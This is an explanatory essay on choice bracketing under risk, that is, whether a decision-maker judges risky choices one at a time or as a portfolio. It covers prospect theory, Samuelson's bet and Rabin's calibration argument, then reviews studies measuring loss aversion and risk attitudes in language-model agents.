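# Do language model agents judge risky decisions one at a time or as a portfolio?

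## What it means to judge risks separately or together

Choice bracketing is the way a decision-maker groups choices before weighing them. Someone who faces several risks can judge each one alone, which economists call narrow bracketing, or judge the combined result, which they call broad bracketing. The two methods sometimes lead to opposite choices. Psychologists and economists have studied the difference in people since the early 1980s. The question now applies to language models too, because people use them as agents, giving them a goal and letting them take a series of actions, such as placing trades or changing software, many of which can go wrong.

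### Two bets on one coin

Take one toss of a fair coin and two bets on it, with amounts in dollars.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +110 | −100 |
| Bet 2 | −100 | +110 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 |

Each bet has an expected value (the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability) of 5 dollars, but can lose 100. Someone who takes both cannot lose money, because one bet wins whenever the other loses, for a net gain of 10 dollars on either side of the coin.

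Now suppose the chooser counts a dollar lost as heavily as 2.25 dollars gained. Judged alone, bet 1 scores half of 110 minus half of 2.25 × 100, which is 55 − 112.5 = −57.5. Not betting scores zero, so the chooser refuses. Bet 2 has the same amounts and odds, so the chooser refuses it too and misses out on the 10 dollars. If the chooser had added the bets together first, there would have been no possible loss, so the 2.25 weighting would not have applied.

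Refusing both is a dominated choice, meaning it is worse than an available alternative no matter how lucky the agent is. Risk aversion cannot justify it, because the alternative carries no risk.

### The definitions

*Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) provides the standard definitions. People bracket broadly when they assess the consequences of many choices together, and narrowly when they make each choice in isolation. The bracket is the set of risks they evaluate together. Read and colleagues argued that broad brackets generally lead to better results, that people often fail to use them even when they could, and that a narrower bracket is sometimes better.

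The phrase is a few years older. Read and Loewenstein (1995) used it in *Diversification Bias* to help explain an experiment by Itamar Simonson. In that experiment, 64% of people who picked three snacks in advance, for three different days, picked three different ones, compared with 9% of people who picked each snack on the day. Part of their explanation was that people who choose three snacks at once treat them as a small portfolio and diversify, while people who choose one at a time take their favourite. The wider bracket seems to have made people's choices worse here, because they planned for more variety than they later wanted.

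*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) gives a sharper definition that is useful for experiments. A person faces several menus at once and picks one option from each, and only the sum of the picks matters. A broad bracketer picks the combination whose sum they most prefer. A narrow bracketer applies the same preferences to each menu as if the others did not exist.

A chooser could also mix the two views, giving some weight to the separate scores of the two coin bets, which add up to −115, and the rest to the combined score of 10. A weight of only 8% on the separate scores brings the total to zero, and with any more the chooser prefers to take neither bet. In Ellis and Freeman's experiments, though, a mixture best described only 5% of the subjects, compared with 73% for pure narrow bracketing and 14% for pure broad bracketing.

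With some preferences, narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices. A risk-neutral chooser, who ranks gambles by expected value alone, values the coin bets at 5 each and the pair at 10, and accepts either way. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that the two kinds of bracketing always lead to identical choices exactly when preferences are additive, meaning that the value of one outcome does not depend on what else the person gets. An experimenter can therefore find out how someone brackets only if that person's preferences are not additive. Similarly, a language model that accepts both coin bets may have judged them together, or it may be risk-neutral.

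### How a chooser scores a risk

Few people are risk-neutral. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives the example of a choice between an 85% chance of winning $1,000 and a sure $800. The gamble has the higher expected value, $850, but a large majority of people take the sure $800.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people weigh the usefulness of money rather than its amount, and that each extra dollar is worth a little less to someone who already has many. Economists call this usefulness utility, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the usual version, utility depends on a person's total wealth. This version assumes broad bracketing, which means judging each bet together with the others, because total wealth includes the results of them all.

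Bernoulli's idea does not explain why anyone of ordinary means would refuse bet 1. Suppose a person has 10,000 dollars and their utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common choice. The bet's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would find exactly as good as the gamble, is then about 4.45 dollars, only slightly below the expected value of 5. This person would turn the bet down only if their wealth were below 1,100 dollars.

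Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, does explain the refusal. In this theory people measure outcomes from a reference point, usually the state they are in now, and see gains and losses where Bernoulli saw levels of wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value of an outcome x as:

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

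When the exponents α and β are below 1, they produce diminishing sensitivity: the step from 100 to 200 dollars feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, for losses as well as gains. The factor λ measures loss aversion, and λ = 1 means there is none. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With the exponents included, bet 1 scores about −33 instead of −57.5, and the chooser still refuses it.

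The last part of the theory is probability weighting. People treat small chances as larger than they are, and moderate and large chances as smaller. In place of a probability p, the theory uses the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The certainty equivalents in the 1992 experiment show the effect directly. The median subject valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, and a 95% chance of the same prize at only 78.

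These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid a flat 25 dollars whatever they chose. The figure of 2.25 is the median of 25 fitted values, so it is better treated as a typical size than as a constant. A simpler measurement in the same experiment gave a similar result. To accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median student wanted an even chance of winning 202 dollars, far more than a prize of 110.

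Zhang (2021) points out in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* that evidence of loss aversion is valid only if we ignore the wealth subjects have from decisions outside the laboratory. A student who considered the experimenter's coin toss together with their rent, savings and job prospects would hardly notice it as a loss. So the estimate of 2.25 for λ already assumes a narrow bracket, which matters for everything built on λ. Prospect theory does not specify the bracket. Tversky and Kahneman put a framing stage before valuation, in which the person works out what the options and outcomes are, but they conceded that no formal theory of that stage existed.

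Narrow bracketing can also make people take too much risk. Each additional dollar of loss feels less painful than the last, an effect called diminishing sensitivity, so most people prefer an 85% chance of losing 1,000 dollars to a sure loss of 800. In *Is broad bracketing always better?*, Webb and Shu (2017) offered 144 people a choice between a sure loss and a long run of small gambles that would lose more on average. Most people gambled when they were given a description of a single gamble and the number of plays, but most took the sure loss when they were shown the spread of total results.

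### Four things that look like bracketing

Psychologists have used "framing" both for bracketing and for the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example of the second, a disease threatens 600 people. Told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of respondents chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Respondents faced a single choice, so bracketing cannot explain the difference. Someone unaffected by such wording could still refuse both coin bets.

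Mental accounting of purchases is more closely related. The economist Richard Thaler described consumers who keep a separate budget for each kind of good. For example, a household might skip a cheap dinner because it has spent its restaurant money, even though it hasn't touched its clothing money. In Ellis and Freeman's terms, such people bracket broadly within a category and narrowly across categories. But mental accounting need not involve chance, and it groups decisions by type of good.

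Correlation neglect is harder to distinguish from narrow bracketing. *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice* (Eyster and Weizsäcker, 2016) defines it as treating correlated variables as uncorrelated. If a chooser adds up the two bets but treats them as bets on two different coins, the pair looks like a 25% chance of winning 220 dollars, a 50% chance of winning 10 and a 25% chance of losing 200. With λ = 2.25, that scores 55 + 5 − 112.5 = −52.5, so the chooser refuses the pair, as a narrow bracketer would. According to Zhang, a narrow bracketer sees correctly how the risks move together but optimises each one in isolation, while someone who neglects correlation optimises over all of them but is wrong about how they are linked. Because both errors lead to refusal, the one-coin pair is a poor test for narrow bracketing, although it illustrates the idea well. Experiments on narrow bracketing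 usually use independent risks, so that a subject who assumes independence makes no mistake.

Judging risks separately can also be confused with having a short time horizon. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, define intertemporal choices as those that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times. An impatient person gives less weight to what comes later. The coin bets both pay out at once, so patience does not help anyone see that they cancel. The two ideas are easy to confuse in investing, where a person who checks a portfolio every day sees more losses than one who checks it every year, even if both care equally about their retirement. Economists call the combination of loss aversion and frequent, separate evaluation "myopic loss aversion", where "myopic" refers to how often the investor evaluates and does not imply impatience.

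### What could be the bracket for a language model

It is fairly clear what a very broad bracket would contain for a person, who has one life and one bank balance, but there are several possibilities for a language model.

The smallest case is a single question, where a user puts both coin bets in one prompt and the model has every number it needs. If it refuses both, it has either failed to add them up or added them up wrongly.

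A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. A user might offer bet 1, get a refusal, talk about something else and then offer bet 2. The first bet is still in the context window, so the model could point out that the two should be considered together, even though the user hasn't asked it to.

For an agent, the natural bracket is often the whole task. A model that repairs an online shop's software may run hundreds of commands, and the shop's owner cares whether the shop works at the end. But a long task can outgrow the context window. The software around the model may then replace the older text with a summary, and the model can no longer weigh any risk the summary omits together with later ones.

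Stored memory can let an agent consider decisions made weeks apart together. An agent that manages a portfolio and starts afresh each morning knows about yesterday's positions only if it, or the software around it, saved a note of them or can look them up.

The widest possible portfolio covers the bets of all copies of a model running at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each take bet 1 for a different user, each on a separate coin. Together they gain 50,000 dollars on average, and the chance that they lose money overall is about one in a million. If they all bet on the same coin, they are equally likely to win 1.1 million dollars or lose a million. In both cases, a single copy is given one bet and usually has no information about whether the other copies' bets depend on the same coin.

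Read and colleagues faulted people for failing to judge choices together (broad bracketing) when they could. That criticism does not apply to a copy of a model that cannot see the other copies' bets. The company that trains the model is better placed to judge the bets together, because the attitude to risk it trains in will govern every copy. Whether the company should add up gains and losses that fall on different people is a separate question about how to train models.

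When a model makes purchases for people, the number of choices it judges together can affect how much they spend. Suppose an agent buys 50 appliances for an office, and the seller offers a 20-dollar warranty on each against a 4% chance of a 300-dollar repair. A chooser with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters who considers one appliance at a time would narrowly decide to buy the warranty, because it would weight the 4% chance as nearly 10%. The 50 warranties cost 1,000 dollars and save an average of 600 dollars in repairs, and the same chooser would decline them if it considered the whole order at once. A trading agent could likewise turn down one favourable position after another because each might lose. An agent that runs software could instead take too much risk by approving hundreds of commands that each look safe enough alone.

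## When the bracket changes the choice

The best-known example of the bracket reversing a choice is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. Samuelson (1963) recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty* that one colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets.

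Loss aversion can produce this pattern. Suppose the colleague has λ = 2.5 and otherwise values money linearly. One play scores half of 200 minus half of 2.5 × 100, which is −25, so he refuses. If he adds up two plays before judging them, he gets:

| Result of two plays | Probability | Value | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +400 | 1/4 | 400 | 100 |
| +100 | 1/2 | 100 | 50 |
| −200 | 1/4 | −500 | −125 |

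The total is +25, and he accepts. A narrow bracketer with the same λ would score −25 twice and refuse both plays.

With two plays, the bracket changes the choice only if λ is between 2 and 3. One play scores 100 − 50λ and two plays together score 150 − 50λ, so a chooser with λ below 2 accepts in both cases and a chooser with λ above 3 refuses in both. With three plays the upper limit rises to 5, but the lower limit stays at 2 however many plays there are. To infer a language model's bracket from its response to this bet, an experimenter therefore needs to know the model's λ, which the next section covers.

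### Preferences for which the bracket does not matter

A risk-neutral chooser makes the same choices whether it judges gambles one at a time or as a portfolio, as the coin bets in the previous section illustrated. This holds even if the gambles are linked, as long as the total payoff is the sum of the individual payoffs, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

One kind of risk-averse chooser is also unaffected, provided the gambles are independent. This chooser has exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−rx), where a larger r means more aversion to risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then

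C(X) = −(1/r) ln E[e^(−rX)]

where E stands for the average over outcomes. For two gambles X and Y, e^(−r(X+Y)) is the product of e^(−rX) and e^(−rY). If the gambles are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

With r = 0.01, one play of Samuelson's bet is worth about −35.5 dollars to this chooser, and a hundred plays are worth about −3,554 dollars. A chooser of this kind who refuses one play will refuse any number of them, whether they judge the plays one at a time or together.

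The derivation fails if the gambles are linked. The two bets on one coin from the previous section each win 110 dollars or lose 100. With r = 0.01, each is worth about −42 dollars alone, but together they guarantee a gain of 10 dollars. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) notes that any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral will make a dominated combination of choices in some series of linked gambles.

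Their own theorem concerns independent gambles. They define the risk premium as the gap between a gamble's expected value and its certainty equivalent, and prove that a narrow bracketer can make a dominated pair of choices whenever adding a fixed sum to every outcome changes the premium. Samuelson's bet is an example. A chooser with λ = 2.5 would rather accept a sure loss of 5 dollars, which scores −12.5, than take the bet, which scores −25. Adding 100 dollars to both outcomes turns the bet into an even chance of 300 dollars or nothing, which the same chooser values at its expected value of 150 dollars and prefers to a sure 145. Someone who faces both choices and judges them separately therefore has an even chance of gaining 295 dollars or losing 5. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of gaining 345 or 45 dollars, which is 50 dollars better whether the bet wins or loses.

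Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with linear or exponential utility can judge gambles separately without ever choosing a dominated combination. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) identifies all the preferences with this property, including those that don't maximise expected utility. In its example, a trader at a bank picks a futures contract while an administrator independently picks an insurance policy for the building. Their choices are sure to avoid a dominated result for the bank only if both rank gambles by the same weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents. The average can mix different values of r, including negative ones, which describe a taste for risk. The same holds for one person who makes both choices separately.

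A test of bracketing needs non-additive preferences, which can arise without risk. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, hired online workers to decode letters into numbers, a task tedious enough that later sequences should feel worse than earlier ones. One group chose between 15 sequences for a total of 6 dollars and 30 sequences for a larger total. Another group faced the same totals, but had to do the first 15 sequences and chose only whether to do 15 more for extra pay. Workers who considered the compulsory and optional work together would demand the same extra pay in either group. In one version, the first group demanded 2.88 dollars on average and the second only 2.07, as if the second group had overlooked how tired they would already be. If every sequence had been equally unpleasant, both groups could have demanded the same amount whether they bracketed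 narrowly or broadly.

### Samuelson's theorem

In a hundred tosses, Samuelson's colleague would gain 5,000 dollars on average, and he would come out ahead if he called at least 34 correctly. The chance of calling fewer is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson still thought his colleague was making a mistake, because the worst possible loss grows from 100 dollars to 10,000, and a person who maximises expected utility must weigh the size of that loss as well as its small probability.

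He proved that a person who would refuse one play at every level of wealth within some range must also refuse any series of independent plays that keeps their wealth inside that range.

The proof works backwards from the last toss. Write W₀ for wealth at the start and Wₖ for wealth after k tosses. Whatever Wₖ₋₁ turns out to be, the person would refuse another toss there, so the toss lowers expected utility. If we average over all possible values of Wₖ₋₁, we get E[u(Wₖ)] < E[u(Wₖ₋₁)]. This holds for every toss, and therefore

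E[u(Wₙ)] < E[u(Wₙ₋₁)] < … < u(W₀).

Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at any wealth from 10,000 dollars below his present level to 20,000 above it. Under expected utility, a hundred tosses are then worse than 99, which are worse than 98, and so on down to none, so he violates expected utility if he agrees to a hundred.

But the condition on wealth is demanding, and the loss-averse chooser with λ = 2.5 does not meet it. If their reference point stays at today's wealth, their preferences amount to an ordinary utility function with a kink at that point, and they refuse a single play only when their wealth is within about 33 dollars of the kink. The first toss takes them outside that range, to 200 dollars above the kink or 100 below. In either case, a second toss adds 50 to the score, so two plays score −25 + 50 = 25. If the reference point moved to their new wealth after every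 toss, they would refuse the second toss for the same reason as the first.

Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series of tosses might well be the best choice for someone who would accept single tosses at higher levels of wealth, provided losses did not become unbearable at lower levels. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, later showed that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility even if one would refuse each bet alone. So when a chooser refuses one play but accepts a hundred, an experimenter has evidence that the chooser combines the plays, but cannot tell from that alone whether the chooser is being irrational.

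The colleague might have defended himself with another rule, picking whichever option is more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson considered this rule and rejected it, since anyone following it would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also lead to circular preferences. Let X be a gamble slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and let Z be slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. A person following the rule would choose X over doing nothing and doing nothing over Z, but would choose Z over X, because Z turns out better roughly three times in four.

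Samuelson said his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of 2 dollars against 1. Together, these have the same expected gain as the original single bet, 50 dollars, and the same maximum loss, 100 dollars, but they almost never lose money overall. Similarly, an insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its possible losses, and its owners become safer only if more of them share those losses. A description of a repeated bet therefore needs the stake per play as well as the number of plays. Dividing a fixed total stake into more plays makes nearly any risk-averse chooser more willing to play, but if each play keeps its full stake, the effect of adding plays depends on the chooser's preferences and on the bracket.

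### Why people's small refusals suggest narrow bracketing

Many people refuse a coin flip that would win them 110 dollars or lose them 100. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin showed that a utility function over total wealth cannot plausibly explain this, because under such a function even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones.

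Suppose each extra dollar adds less to a person's utility than the one before, and the person would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth. Let one unit be the utility of the last 100 dollars they own. Because they refuse the bet, the next 110 dollars are worth less than one unit. The last 100 of those 110 dollars are worth at most 10/11 of the whole block, since later dollars add less utility. The person would refuse the bet at this higher wealth too, so the next block of 110 dollars is worth less than those 100, and therefore less than 10/11 of a unit. Each further block is likewise worth less than 10/11 of the one before, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

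Now divide the first 1,000 dollars below the person's wealth into ten blocks of 100. Losing the first block costs one unit, and losing the second costs at least as much. The third costs at least 1.1 units. To see why, imagine the person 200 dollars poorer and still refusing the bet. Losing another 100 dollars would hurt more than regaining 110 would help, and that 110 consists of the whole second block and a tenth of the first. By the same reasoning, each later block costs at least 10% more than the one two places above it. All ten cost at least

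2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2 units.

Since 12.2 is more than 11, this person must refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,000, however large the prize.

Nobody knows how they would choose at every level of wealth, but the argument also works under a weaker assumption. If a person refuses the small bet whenever their wealth is below 300,000 dollars, then at any wealth below 290,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing 2,000 dollars or winning 12 million. A person with exponential utility who refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 must also refuse any even chance of losing 764 dollars or more, whatever the prize. So exponential utility, the risk-averse utility function that makes the bracket harmless, poorly describes people who refuse small bets. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, by Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal, extended arguments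 like Rabin's to many theories that drop expected utility.

Some economists replied that Rabin's problem disappears if utility depends on the income from a bet instead of total wealth. This keeps the mathematics of expected utility, but a person who considers only the income from one bet has already left their other money out of the bracket. In another paper called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) combined people's risky choices in an experiment in Paraguay with survey data on their incomes, and took the results as evidence of narrow bracketing.

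Loss aversion explains the small refusals more naturally, but only if people ignore the other risks they face. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* with hardly any assumptions about preferences. They consider a person whose wealth is already uncertain, perhaps because of investments or health, and who is offered an independent coin toss to win 110 dollars or lose 100. The bet can change whether the person ends up below any given level of wealth, such as 50,000 dollars. Losing takes them below that level if they would otherwise have ended up to 100 dollars above it, and winning takes them over it if they would have ended up to 110 dollars below. When wealth is uncertain enough, it is more likely to fall in the wider 110-dollar range, so the bet reduces the chance of ending below 50,000 dollars. If this is true at every level of wealth,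 refusing the bet is a dominated choice.

Modest uncertainty is enough to make refusing this bet a dominated choice. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the required standard deviation is 1,997 dollars, or 200 dollars for a bet of 11 against 10. An investor with 100,000 dollars in an S&P 500 index fund faces a standard deviation of about 1,000 dollars over a day and 15,000 over a year. Yet Barberis, Huang and Thaler found that 71% of a group of bank clients with median wealth above 10 million dollars refused a hypothetical bet of 550 dollars against 500. The logistic threshold for that bet is 9,984 dollars, about the daily standard deviation on 1 million dollars in the same fund.

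The proof works only if large losses are likely enough. Under a normal distribution, extreme losses are too rare unless something such as bankruptcy limits how far the person's wealth can fall. With average wealth of 100,000 dollars and a floor of zero, the threshold for the bet of 110 against 100 rises to 10,498 dollars. The theorem is consistent with exponential utility, even though exponential utility makes a chooser ignore independent background risk. When losses are as likely as the theorem requires, an exponential chooser who would refuse the bet alone has an expected utility of minus infinity whether or not they take it, and so has no basis for refusing. The remaining explanations for refusing the bet are that people choose dominated options even when they consider all their risks, or that they consider the bet alone. The second seems much more likely, since people rarely choose an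 option they can see is dominated.

Neither argument carries over directly to language models. Both depend on wealth and risks that a person has outside the experiment, and a model has none unless the prompt supplies them. If a model refuses a bet to win 110 or lose 100 when the prompt mentions no other money, the refusal isn't evidence of narrow bracketing, because the model had nothing else to consider alongside the bet. To use this kind of evidence, an experimenter has to describe other risks in the prompt and check whether the model still refuses.

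### Separating narrow bracketing from correlation neglect

The previous section distinguished narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, in which a person adds up the outcomes but treats linked risks as independent. Zhang formalizes this distinction by changing the independence axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q also prefers a coin toss between P and a third lottery R to a coin toss between Q and R. Zhang keeps the axiom when one source of risk changes and the other stays fixed, but weakens it when both change. This leaves only a few ways to value a pair of risks.

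A chooser who follows expected utility weights each combined outcome by its true probability. One who only neglects correlation does the same, but uses the product of the separate probabilities instead of the true one. A fully narrow bracketer reduces each risk to its certainty equivalent and adds the two. Zhang calls the remaining possibility backward induction bracketing, which is narrow only in how it values the second bet. For each outcome of the first bet, this chooser correctly works out the second bet's possible outcomes and their probabilities, but then replaces that bet with a certainty equivalent that ignores how much the first bet has won or lost.

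Two pairs of bets are enough to tell these four choosers apart. The first is two plays of Samuelson's bet on separate coins, and the second is the earlier pair of bets on one coin. The table gives the sure amount, in dollars, that each pair is worth to a chooser with λ = 2.5.

| Method | Two plays of Samuelson's bet, separate coins | Two bets on one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +25 | +10 |
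| Correlation neglect only | +25 | −26 |
| Backward induction bracketing | −17 | +10 |
| Full narrow bracketing | −20 | −56 |

The coins in the first pair are independent, so there is no correlation to neglect, and someone who refuses that pair is bracketing narrowly on at least one side. Someone who accepts the first pair and refuses the second is adding the outcomes but neglecting the correlation between them. A full narrow bracketer also neglects the correlation, because it appears only when the bets are considered together.

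Zhang's formula for narrow bracketing also differs from an older one, which adds the utilities of the separate bets instead of their certainty equivalents. Suppose a person values money by its square root. On the older formula, two sure payments of 100 dollars score 10 + 10 = 20, while a payment of 225 dollars and a payment of nothing score 15, so the formula predicts that the person will choose 200 dollars over 225. Adding certainty equivalents avoids this implausible prediction, because a sure payment's certainty equivalent is the payment itself. On Zhang's account, a narrow bracketer can therefore add sure amounts correctly. A language model that totals a list of payments correctly may still judge gambles one at a time.

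### When stakes compound

In Samuelson's bet, the stakes are the same on every play, and considering the plays together makes the bet more attractive. The opposite can happen when each play puts all of a person's wealth at risk. Suppose a coin toss increases wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The expected growth is 5% per play, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who gets equal numbers of each loses 10% every two plays. The typical growth factor is √0.9, or about 0.949 per play.

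The gap widens over a long series. Someone who starts with 1,000 dollars and plays 100 times has an expected final wealth of about 131,500 dollars but a median of about 5 dollars. They need at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. The high average comes from a few very lucky runs.

Whether the series looks bad depends on what the person wants. A risk-neutral chooser accepts one play and accepts a hundred. A chooser with logarithmic utility refuses both, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition and each play lowers expected utility by the same amount. The bracket matters only if the chooser's attitude to risk lies between these two. For example, a person might have 1,000 dollars and be saving for a 2,000-dollar machine, valuing every dollar equally up to that price and having no use for more. One play is worth 1,050 dollars on average, so a narrow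 bracketer takes it and keeps playing as long as each new toss looks as good as the first. A hundred plays are worth only about 288 dollars to this person, because nearly all of the expected winnings are money beyond the 2,000 dollars they can use, so a broad bracketer who had to commit to the whole series would refuse. Small chances of failure can likewise accumulate over an agent's actions and make a series worse than any single step suggests.

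Considering the whole series can also lead a person to stake less instead of refusing. If they bet a quarter of their wealth each time, heads multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9. The expected growth falls to 1.25% per play, but the typical growth factor rises to about 1.006, so wealth now tends to grow.

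## Do models have the risk attitudes that make bracketing matter?

Two plays of Samuelson's bet can show whether a loss-averse chooser judges the plays separately or together only if λ is between 2 and 3. For other values of λ, an experimenter has to change the prize. If the possible loss stays at 100 dollars, the chooser accepts one play when the win is above 100λ dollars, and two plays judged together when it is above 50(1 + λ) dollars, so the bracket affects the choice only when the win is between those two amounts.

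| λ | Wins for which the bracket matters (two plays, loss of 100 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 162.50 to 225 |
| 1.59 | 129.50 to 159 |
| 1.28 | 114 to 128 |
| 1.04 | 102 to 104 |
| 1 | none |

The top row describes the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and the next three give estimates for language models. Even a λ of 1.59 is too low for Samuelson's bet to show whether a model judges plays one at a time or as a portfolio, however many the experimenter offers.

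### Estimates of loss aversion

The model estimates in the table come from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Nine chat models chose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Some gambles could bring only gains, some only losses, and some either. Each model stood in for 30 participants, who made 90 choices each. The fitted values of λ ran from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's students and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis of human studies. For the two models that Marks and Vollberg examined most closely, Kimi K2.5 had a λ between 1.07 and 1.28, and GPT-5 nano had one between 1.005 and 1.04.

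The models at the two ends of the range, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, deserve little weight. GPT-4o mini took 54% of gambles even when the sure amount had the higher expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick took few gambles whether they were good or bad. Five of the other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and at most 10% of those with a lower one.

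When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models took the sure amount. A risk-neutral chooser could also do this, since it doesn't lower the average payoff. But this tendency can look like mild risk aversion, and it affects several of the estimates below.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When a model rated one outcome at a time, it usually rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains at 76% of the maximum positive rating and small losses at only 19% of the maximum negative rating. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models chose between options, so a model's ratings of how losses feel poorly predict its λ.

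Loss aversion seems to have fallen as models improved. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four OpenAI models with 747 people on the same task. The task was 90 choices between a sure number of points and an even gamble, with instructions to collect as many points as possible. GPT-3.5 had the highest loss-aversion coefficient (λ). GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the human level, and GPT-4.1 gave losses the same weight as gains, or slightly less.

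Some studies have found much more erratic values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used three series of lottery choices designed for people, whose λ in the original study was 2.63. The first two series measure attitudes to gains and probabilities, and the third measures loss aversion. The seven models' values were:

| Model | λ | Acceptable fit? |
|---|---|---|
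| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | no |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | yes |

A fit counted as acceptable if the theory's predicted choice shares were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and the theory explained the choices clearly better than guessing. The values of 0.01 are at the edge of the range the fitting allowed, so they suggest irregular choices more than indifference to losses. Replacing the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely" changed the estimates again.

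The 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini is hard to reconcile with the 1.04 or less that Marks and Vollberg found for the smaller GPT-5 nano. Much of the gap may be due to a rule in Wang, Lin and colleagues' experiment, which let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason step by step but forbade them to calculate expected values. If reasoning models are close to risk-neutral because they do that calculation, an experiment that bans it measures behavior that would be rare in practice.

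### Reasoning, wording and ties

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that models trained to reason chose much more like maximisers of expected payoff than conversational models did. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, and varied the order, the wording and the kind of explanation requested. They then correlated how often each model picked an option with what a maximiser of expected payoff would pick. Among the leading models, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had chosen gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

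Comparisons between pairs of openly available models suggest that training for mathematics contributes to the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The standard version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Larger models also tended to be closer to expected value than smaller ones, and somewhat closer to people.

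Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which is closer to how an agent learns from experience. With these lists, the choices of all the leading models moved away from expected value, moderately for reasoning models and by a large amount for conversational ones. A model that is nearly risk-neutral when given exact odds may therefore be less so when it has to infer them.

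Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reported that wording strongly affected choices, even in reasoning models. He ran 2,550 trials with five models. Each trial offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value. In a scenario about a coach with two minutes left in a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic in 0.8% of trials when the game was tied and 85.6% when the team was behind, as prospect theory predicts for losses. A scenario about changing careers had the opposite effect: the models chose the safe option in 87% of trials when the text described a threat and 42% when it described an opportunity. Wording made little difference in a scenario about a business merger. When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the pattern that prospect theory predicts disappeared.

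Payne's results are compatible with risk neutrality, because all his options had the same expected value. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer any of them, so even a slight influence from the story can determine its choice. The championship scenario also changes more than the wording, and a coach who wants to win has good reason to treat its two versions differently. In the tied game, the safe tactic guarantees a lead of half a point, which could win the title. In the other version, the team is 15 points behind, and the tactics can only stop the gap from growing by a point or two.

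Buchanan and Foster (2026) provide the clearest evidence against risk neutrality in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. Their preferences were also somewhat unstable, since adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

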